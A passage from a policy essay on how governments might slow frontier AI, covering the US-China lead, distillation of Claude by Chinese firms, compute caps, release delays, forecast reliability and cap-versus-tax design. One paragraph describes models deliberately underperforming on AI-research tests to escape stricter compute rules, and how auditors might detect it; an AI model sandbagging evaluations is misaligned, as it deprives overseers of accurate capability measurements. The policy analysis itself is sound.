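It took the current gap from Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The data for this figure appear to end in December 2025. Epoch has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight, so the gap between the countries may have narrowed, although Epoch was not comparing countries in that analysis.

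Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

ChinaTalk credits the rest of the calculation to the IFP. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends in how capabilities grow with compute suggest that this gives the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover 6.5 of those months through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch measured.

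The match is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk believes the true gap is nine months. If so, compute must be worth more than 13 months or distillation less than 6.5. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese companies gain more than 6.5 months from following American ones because, besides distilling their models, they buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, read about new techniques and sometimes steal secrets. On those assumptions, China would be more than 15 months behind without American help, compared with ChinaTalk's main estimate of 13 to 14.

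Chinese companies seem to copy programming ability more than any other skill, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. ChinaTalk reports that the company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February, and that MiniMax focused on having Claude write software. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

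### Compute limits and release delays

A limit on research compute slows American progress at the frontier. It also leaves Chinese companies with less to copy, but only once the slowdown reaches the models they can see. A release delay withholds models from Chinese companies immediately and need not slow American research. If copying saves Chinese companies six months and American companies release their models six months later, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects a delay to preserve or widen the true gap between the two countries, and a compute limit to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

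The size of the compute limit matters a lot. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same, a doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies this figure to cuts in American research compute. It assumes that Chinese companies devote the same share of their compute to research as American companies did before the cut, and that the cut lasts long enough to have its full effect.

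| Cut in US research compute | Remaining advantage over China | Lead from compute, before copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months |
| To a half | 8-fold | 9.8 months |
| To a sixth | 2.7-fold | 4.6 months |
| To a twelfth | 1.3-fold | 1.3 months |

Halving research compute would shrink the lead by about a quarter. The AI Futures Project's 5% rule, which cuts the hypothetical company's research compute to a twelfth, would eventually eliminate nearly all of the lead. ChinaTalk's reassurance therefore applies to a moderate limit, or to a severe one that ends early.

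A long release delay would also make the two countries' progress harder to compare. If American companies released everything six months late and Chinese companies kept their current pace, Epoch's seven-month gap would shrink to about one month. China would seem to have caught up, even though the unreleased American models would be as far ahead as before. A Chinese official who saw only public models might mistake an American release delay for a real slowdown.

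### Does any slowdown give up the lead?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). If the United States halted and Chinese companies kept their present speed, they would catch up in that time.

The AI Futures Project similarly estimates the current lead at four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up during an American halt, which implies that Chinese companies working alone would advance at a third to two-thirds of the American pace.

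The AI Futures Project's figure of a year is close to ChinaTalk's 13 months, but they measure different things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. ChinaTalk estimates the first, assuming China could not learn from American models. The AI Futures Project forecasts the second, which is more uncertain.

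Much of the disagreement with Sacks therefore depends on how much Chinese companies need American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to think that copying has limits. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because distillation would help ByteDance catch up with competitors but make it hard to overtake them. But if Anthropic's new defences work, China will soon learn much less from American models anyway, and a slowdown would deprive it of little more.

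The calculation also assumes that China stays short of chips. Epoch expects export controls on chipmaking equipment and weak software for Chinese chips to hold the country back for some years. But Chinese developers smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety.

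Security could matter as much as speed. The AI Futures Project doubts that American companies can keep a determined government from stealing their models. If so, racing ahead could give China the most advanced models almost as soon as they exist, while a slowdown spent on better security might leave the United States further ahead. The group also points out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. It thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so of time by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

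China might also choose to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. The sprint stops when that player decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not when it gets fewer chips. The model is simple, but the result suggests that evidence of accidents could do more than export controls to persuade China to slow down.

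### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and their governments began a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next talks were due at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The only other measure reported is the unspecified "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned that month.

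These plans do not limit either country's compute, models or speed of development, so neither government has made a commitment the other could check. Sharing test methods could at least help each understand what the other's reviews measure.

The warning channel may fail when it is most needed. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. The episode's summary adds that China's handling of Covid suggests it might close itself off after a major incident instead of sharing what happened.

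The IFP wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop means of monitoring foreign AI compute without the other country's help, as satellites monitored missile launchers under SALT.

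## How reliable are the forecasts these judgements need?

To set a compute cap, a government must estimate how fast companies' compute will grow, how quickly algorithmic efficiency will rise, how much capability a given amount of compute will yield, and how much AI will speed up AI research. A regulator that reviews models one at a time needs several of the same estimates, and must also predict how many models will cross its threshold. Forecasts of most of these quantities differ enough to change what a rule would achieve.

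### Growth of compute

Past growth is fairly well documented. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

The future growth rate of compute is harder to estimate. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the compute available for AI using two estimates of annual growth, 6.3-fold based on past training runs and 3.4-fold from a detailed forecast. Over three years, the first would give a 250-fold increase and the second a 39-fold increase. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight as the higher, a weighting they call subjective, and settled on 4.1-fold.

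Growth in compute may also slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that the company's compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

Financial analysts' recent forecasts of AI hardware sales have been too low. According to S&P Global (2026), the consensus forecast for Micron's 2027 sales of DRAM, a type of memory used with AI chips, rose 50% between March and August 2026. S&P Global compares this with 2023, when analysts kept raising their estimates of Nvidia's data-centre sales. But memory prices have also risen, so sales forecasts in dollars are an imperfect guide to the amount of hardware that companies will have.

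### How soon would better algorithms offset a cut?

The estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains in a list compiled by Cunningham and colleagues vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, a 3-fold gain in efficiency. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.5-fold a year, while Ho estimated 10-fold in a 2026 analysis. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining efficiency improves faster at larger scales, by 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

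The table applies these rates, and three made-up rates that show the pattern, to the 12-fold cut in the hypothetical company's research compute. The cut is offset once the company can use a twelfth of the compute to train a model as good as the best it could have trained just before the cut. Without the rule, the company could have trained a much better model by then.

| Efficiency gain a year | What the rate describes | Years to offset the cut | Years if the cut also slows discoveries |
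|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the frontier | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole training process | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 6-fold | Made-up rate | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | Whole training process | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | Made-up rate | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | Made-up rate | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The third column is the logarithm of 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. This calculation is too simple because it assumes the company keeps finding better algorithms at the old pace after losing eleven-twelfths of its research compute. The last column uses the earlier square-root example, in which the company makes 29% as many discoveries as before. A 3-fold yearly gain then shrinks to about 1.4-fold, so the company needs almost eight years to offset the cut.

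The last column is probably too pessimistic for a company under the 5% allocation rule, whose research compute would keep growing. If that compute grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still rose 3-fold a year, together they would offset the cut in 1.2 years. The company could also adopt methods that competitors publish. All the estimated rates come from years when research compute was growing quickly, so they are weak evidence about what happens after a large cut.

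Forecasters have disagreed about these two inputs before. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, an older comparison, put tournament forecasters' estimates into one of Epoch AI's models. It found that yearly growth in spending explained most of the difference in results, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress.

### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how less compute affects both training and the search for better algorithms. They measure capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves according to this equation:

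dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues include researchers in the model, whose numbers keep growing, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of half.

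They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

Their estimates imply that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. The next table uses these estimates to calculate the effect of a permanent 12-fold cut in compute, assuming that compute then grows at its old rate and that the search for algorithms has had time to adjust. The table also converts the loss into months, using two growth rates that forecasters have taken from METR's data.

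| What the cut slows | Horizon shortens by a factor of | Months lost if horizons double every 4 months | Months lost if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 3.1 | 7 | 11 |
| Training and the search for algorithms, which needs compute and researchers | 4.4 | 9 | 15 |
| Training and the search for algorithms, which needs only compute | 9.0 | 13 | 22 |

The same cut could thus set a company back by anything from seven to 22 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a different measure of capability, combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points to this score, so a 12-fold cut would lower it by about 16 points through training alone. The AI Futures Project assumes that scores currently rise by 15 points a year, which would make the loss equal to 13 months of progress.

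The effect of a compute limit depends heavily on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a model that excludes, by assumption, the important possibility that AI researchers become so productive that progress accelerates without more compute.

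### Is AI research already feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without more human researchers or more compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use three numbers to judge whether AI's acceleration of research can sustain itself. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain. The third is how much one more point of capability raises research productivity, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate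 that it has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it is getting stronger.

This result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho's 2026 analysis suggests, and the other values stay the same, the required figure falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew fivefold a year, the required figure would rise again to about 11%. AI companies have published almost nothing about how much they spend on running models for research, so outsiders cannot tell which combination of growth rates is right.

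An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose AI is good at making software run faster on chips but poor at designing new kinds of model. If the software already uses half of what the chips can do, its speed can at most double, after which the design work limits further progress. Or AI might improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, but much more slowly at the rest of the economy's work.

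Data on capability are also inconclusive. The IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in the field as of August 2026. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding applied only to well-specified tasks at one company. The evidence of faster progress at Anthropic could be consistent with Epoch AI's results if the gains are narrow, or if Anthropic has sped up more than other companies.

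*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can begin to amplify one another before anyone sees progress speed up, and in which progress can also be rapid without such amplification. This is a theoretical reason not to treat Epoch's finding as ruling out dangerous feedback, or Anthropic's as proving it.

### What the AI Futures Model assumes

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simulation used to project how the nine-month wait and the 5% rule would work. In the first of its three stages, AI takes over coding. In the second, it improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute. The group says only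 some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

Changing some of those guesses shifts the results by years. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, preferred to assume that each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. When he instead assumed a constant pace of doubling, the forecast date for full coding automation became five years later, 2034. When he assumed a constant doubling at the faster pace seen since 2024, the date was 2030.

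The speed of the third stage depends heavily on research taste. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, another member of the group, better taste alone does not produce runaway progress, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of his simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. The group expects the nine-month wait to have its largest effect when AI improves itself rapidly, so this forecast matters for choosing between rules.

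The projected effect of the 5% rule also depends on the group's guess about how much published safety research helps capability. That guess makes the hypothetical company's effective cut sixfold instead of 12-fold. If the whole 25% safety share helped capability as much as ordinary research does, the effective cut would be only twofold. By the simple calculation above, with efficiency rising threefold a year, better algorithms would offset a twofold cut in under eight months, compared with 2.3 years for a 12-fold cut.

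In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the training of the leading AI system, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. Earlier versions left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI system before benefiting from new algorithms. Adding this delay made the projected third stage somewhat slower. The group accepts that it may have overlooked other similar delays.

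It also began to forecast from coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

The starting value is very uncertain. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, which would push the date back to spring 2030. That figure came from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. A reader of the forecast made the more basic objection that uplift may be a poor guide to when a company could dismiss all its programmers, because a tool can make programmers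 many times faster and still be useless without them.

Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which the group finds mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they admit their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

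### The record so far

METR's time horizons are among the best tests of short-range forecasting because METR publishes new values as models appear. The trend depends heavily on the period measured. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours at the slower rate and 86 hours at the faster one. The IFP was still using a doubling time of roughly seven months in its 2026 report.

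It is hard to know whether the faster trend will last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought companies had probably caused it by rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. If so, growth should slow once that kind of training takes up most of the compute. Others might see the same numbers as the beginning of an AI-driven acceleration.

METR is also running out of suitable tests. In May 2026 it said its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks doing them for comparison. Kokotajlo had worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when governments would most want to know whether progress was accelerating. A rule that tightens as models improve would need another measure.

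*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a broader test. In August 2026, the project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", described that period well. The scenario also put China about six months behind, close to what Epoch's index showed. But it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. It also overestimated public attention to AI, as measured by surveys, and security at the leading American companies.

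This is a good result for such a specific scenario, though the group graded its own work, chose the measures and dropped some older predictions from the latest round. One of the least accurate predictions was about the speed-up of AI research, which is one of the most important measures for pacing policy. The group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so part of the shortfall comes from overestimating that starting point rather than from misjudging later progress.

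The forecasting model published with *AI 2027* did worse than the scenario. With Lifland's settings, it had predicted a superhuman coder by January 2027 if horizon doublings became easier. The December 2025 model moved that date to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the change to a smaller estimated effect from early research automation. The older model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another year, as did including the compute needed for experiments. Most of the revision came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

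By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's members had median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for Automated Coder, a slightly less demanding milestone. The group's forecasts had moved by several years, first later and then earlier, in under a year and a half. The group estimates that an American slowdown would gain about a year, so errors of several years matter for deciding when to start one.

Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 when he built it, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With updated figures, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Surveys are not obviously better. In 2023, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Those two events should happen at similar times, so the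 answers seem to depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

### How many models will cross a threshold?

A regulator that reviews models individually has to recruit enough examiners before the models arrive. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed various amounts of training compute. The table gives their median forecast of the running total at the end of each year, and the range they considered 90% likely.

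| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast starts with a projection of total AI compute. It assumes that 40% of this compute goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divides the training compute among models of different sizes. The result depends strongly on the share that the largest training run takes. If that run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5%, there could be twenty.

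Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the real count fell within the 90% range every time. They consider this strong support, but it is weaker than it looks because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test partly reused the same data. The estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better check because they had not fitted the method to that year's data. The estimate was 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had counted 24. However, they had supplied the size of the year's largest model as an input.

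When the forecast was made in April 2025, Epoch knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. A count at the end of 2026 would be the first serious test of the forecast, but it will be hard to do well. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and uncertain, and the forecast cannot be scored properly if companies do not disclose their figures. The forecast for models above 10^27 FLOP may be the first to fail. A critic of Anthropic's framework claimed in 2026 that training a frontier model already took about that much compute, and six models released above that level by the end of the year would put the count outside the forecast range.

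Even an accurate count would not equal a regulator's workload. The EU does not regulate models that companies offer only outside the EU, and some large image or video models may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out unreleased models and modified versions, both of which some proposals would put under review.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. They expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend through 2028. A regulator using that threshold could plan its staffing without knowing how fast compute will grow, but it would stop reviewing models that are as capable as before.

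### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Most of the forecasts above are of things that will happen anyway, such as the next model's score or the number of models released. People can compare them with the outcome within a year or two and correct the method. A forecast of what a policy would do is much harder to check, because people can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. If a government imposed the 5% rule and progress slowed by half, sceptics could say it would have slowed without the rule.

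The Clean Power Plan never took effect, which gave an unusual chance to compare the government's forecast of emissions without it against actual emissions. No comparable check exists for the AI rules discussed here, because no government has imposed a large cut in research compute or a nine-month wait. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is voluntary and lasts only about half as long as METR's horizon has recently taken to double.

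Simulations can help people see what their assumptions imply, but they cannot confirm that a rule would work as predicted. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users try out policies under different assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons.

Each kind of rule relies on both types of forecast, in different proportions.

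| Rule | Forecasts that events will test soon | Forecasts about the rule's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Review above a compute threshold | How many models will qualify | Whether review prevents serious harm |
| Capability gate | How capable the next model will be | How long safeguards will take, and whether they will hold |
| Limit on research compute | Growth of compute | How much the limit slows progress |
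| Waiting period | How often new models appear | How much progress depends on the newest models |
| Ceiling on risk | How capable the next model will be | The chance of catastrophe at each company |

The ceiling on risk requires the hardest forecasts, because assessors have to predict how a company will operate while its models and methods are changing quickly. Regulators can enforce a compute limit without estimating the risk of catastrophe, but whoever sets the limit has to predict several years of algorithmic progress or revise the limit often.

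Model-by-model review usually involves shorter forecasts. Suppose an agency must decide whether to allow a three-month training run. If it does not know whether efficiency grows 3-fold or 10-fold a year, its forecast of the finished model could be off by about two points on Epoch's index, or six to seven weeks of progress. An official with the same uncertainty who sets a compute cap for three years could be off by about 23 points, or 19 months. The agency can also test the finished model and correct its next forecast, while the official may not discover the error until the cap has been too loose for some time.

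An agency could forecast a model's overall score on a general index almost exactly and still not expect a jump in the skill that matters. The IFP, for example, describes Claude Mythos as a significant jump in frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

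## How can rules allow for wrong forecasts?

A government can prepare for wrong forecasts by choosing a type of rule that does less damage when the forecast behind it fails, and by deciding beforehand how to correct the rule.

### A cap or a tax?

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared fixing the amount of an activity with fixing its price. A government with perfect information could choose either, because for every cap there is a tax that leads to the same amount. The two differ when the government misjudges what the activity is worth to companies. A cap keeps the amount where the government wanted it but may cost companies far more than expected. Under a tax, companies know what an extra unit will cost them, but the government does not know how many units they will buy.

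For a harmful activity, Weitzman's result comes to this:

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Δ is the average advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value of one more unit. As companies use more, the value of one more unit falls at rate c and the harm from that unit rises at rate b. If b is larger than c, the cap is better.

Suppose the government thinks the hypothetical company should use 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year for capability research. It estimates that, at that level, more compute would be worth $3 billion per 10^27 FLOP to the company and do the same amount of harm. The value falls by $1 billion for every 10^27 FLOP the company adds. The government can set a cap of 3 × 10^27 FLOP or a tax of $3 billion per 10^27 FLOP.

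Now suppose the estimate of value is wrong by $1 billion and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Under the cap, the company uses 3 × 10^27 FLOP either way. Under the tax, it uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP if compute is more valuable than expected and 2 × 10^27 FLOP if it is less valuable. The table shows the average loss compared with a rule based on perfect information.

| Rise in harm per 10^27 FLOP, for each 10^27 FLOP added | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
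|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.08 billion |
| $2 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.67 billion |

Errors about value and harm may also be in the same direction. If AI becomes better at research, research compute will be worth more to companies and will probably be more dangerous too, so a tax would let them use more of it as the danger grew. Weitzman shows in a footnote that such a correlation favours the cap over the tax. In the table's first row, the tax loses its advantage if every $1 billion error about value comes with a $0.25 billion error about harm in the same direction.

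### When nobody can undo the harm

The formula averages gains and losses, measured in money, over a single period. But a catastrophe that ends human control of AI has no sensible price, and later gains cannot make up for it. The formula also leaves out the benefit of a rule that slows development while people learn how large the danger is.

Another assumption is that the government can put probabilities on its possible errors. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, considers a government that knows only which costs are possible and judges each climate policy by its worst case. If the government does not know how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises, the best cap does better than the best tax by this test. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator that knows the average harm from an activity but not which users cause most of it. To protect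 against the worst case, the regulator should set a ceiling on each user's activity. If it knows whether the keenest users do more or less harm than others, a uniform tax can be better.

For AI, that information might not help the case for a tax. felipecalerof notes that a tax is less appealing if the companies willing to pay the most also create the most risk. That could well be true of the companies closest to automating their own research.

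These arguments favour a cap for preventing catastrophe, but its advantage over a tax may be small. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) simulated an economy in which damage rises sharply beyond three degrees of warming. Either policy was far better than none, and the best cap was never more than 10% better than the best tax. One reason is that a cap on emissions does not directly control temperature, just as a compute cap does not directly control capability. Pizer adds that if nobody knows where the danger begins, expected harm rises smoothly, which weakens the case for a cap. He measured harm in lost economic output, so the 10% figure does not apply to human extinction, but both reasons apply to AI. Setting a limit at roughly the right level and correcting it quickly probably matters more than choosing between a cap and a tax.

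### Correcting a rule after it starts

Weitzman pointed out that his comparison would become irrelevant if planners could adjust continually and producers responded immediately. Regulators adjust more slowly than that. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, had in mind pollution rules that stay fixed for about five to ten years. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times in five years.

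| Type of correction | What officials measure | Who decides | How late it could come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shares that follow capability | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | The government, with outside testers | Several months |
| A cap that rises on a schedule | Only the compute companies use | Whoever writes the schedule | Never, unless somebody overrides it |
| A threshold with a yearly review | Compute, spending and current capabilities | An agency or legislature | A year or more |
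| An if-then rule | Whether a stated event has happened | Political leaders, the company, or nobody if the rule is automatic | Days to months |

The AI Futures Project would adjust its compute shares using a measure such as Epoch's index, with some private tests that companies cannot easily game. A company might make its models underperform on tests of AI research to avoid a stricter share. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and having AI systems look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

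If the government tests models every three months and needs another month to change the shares, a jump just after one round of tests would go uncorrected for four months. At the recent rate, models gain about five points on Epoch's index in that time. The new shares would affect only later research, not the models companies already have.

A scheduled cap is easier for companies to plan around. felipecalerof suggests basing the schedule on a forecast of progress, so that the limit tightens or loosens by default unless someone overrides it. But a wrong forecast can leave the limit too tight or too loose. Suppose a cap on training runs doubles each year, and officials expect algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. Effective compute would then grow 36-fold in two years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 400-fold, about 11 times what officials planned for.

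Anthropic's June framework provides for a yearly review of its thresholds. If a new threshold then takes six months to come into force, the old one will still apply 18 months after the previous review. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP would by then train a model that needed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP at that review. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the figure would be 3.2 × 10^26. A yearly review may be enough to decide which companies must file reports, but it is too slow to be the main control on a dangerous capability.

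If-then rules apply when specified events occur. Under the IFP's plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for automated research and plan in advance how to shift staff and compute. Crossing a threshold would only prompt officials to consider the shift. The IFP does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now, and thinks their main value would come from having planned ahead.

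The decision would fall to elected leaders, since the IFP believes nobody else has the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a shift. It also warns that AI progress could speed up with little notice. In its most worrying scenarios, jumps as large as the one it attributes to Claude Mythos come every week or even every day, so a month of deliberation would be far too long.

A numerical trigger leaves less to decide. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company pause development once AI could triple the company's pace of software progress, unless it has protective measures in place. At triple speed, a company that notices two months late has made six months of progress at the usual pace. The trigger also needs a careful definition. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made their work four times faster, but this does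 not mean that the company's software was improving three times as fast.

To save time, felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers, which would impose a limit as soon as a measurement passed a threshold. Officials would not have to decide anything, but somebody would still have to take the measurement, and a faulty measurement could halt safe research.

### When should a limit start?

The AI Futures Project is confident that the government should slow development sharply once companies can roughly automate all their coding. Its members disagree about whether to slow sharply today, partly because their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. All of them want to begin a moderate trial now, such as requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research, so that officials learn how to run a stricter rule.

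Waiting to act until people agree that companies have automated coding is also risky. By then, the models may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have lost interest.

felipecalerof's case against early pauses depends on what he calls critical windows, the stages at which preparation does the most good. Nobody knows in advance where a window begins, so a pause may come too early, and while it lasts nobody finds out more about where the window is.

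A badly timed pause can even shorten the window. Suppose AI would normally take 12 months to pass through the window, and a six-month pause ends just before the window begins. If progress then runs 50% faster than usual while companies catch up, AI passes through in eight months. The pause has added six months before the window, when preparation is less useful, at the expense of four months within it, when preparation is most useful.

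That calculation assumes companies catch up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, and says the truth is somewhere between the two. At the old rate, the window would still last 12 months, but it would start later. Officials could use the delay to hire examiners and set up audits, which do not require the newest models.

felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if harm appears suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation is about as useful early as late. It could also be right if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop leaves enough time. The first two conditions are close to what many people fear about AI that improves itself, so his case against pausing depends on whether tests can give useful warning.

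A fixed starting date would suit neither view. A limit that began in January 2029 would come about two years late if companies automated coding in early 2027, and nearly two years early if they did so in late 2030. It makes more sense to prepare the rule now, test a mild version, and tighten it in response to warning signs that appear well before full automation. Carlsmith also supports "building the brakes" so that governments can slow AI if the evidence becomes stronger.

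### Using two kinds of limit together

A limit on research compute and a capability gate fail in different circumstances, so a government could use both.

| What goes wrong | Limit on research compute | Capability gate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve faster than expected | Becomes too loose | Can still stop a model above the set level |
| Tests understate a model's abilities | Still slows work on its successors | Lets the model through |
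| A company trains many models just below the gate | Limits their combined compute | Lets each one through |
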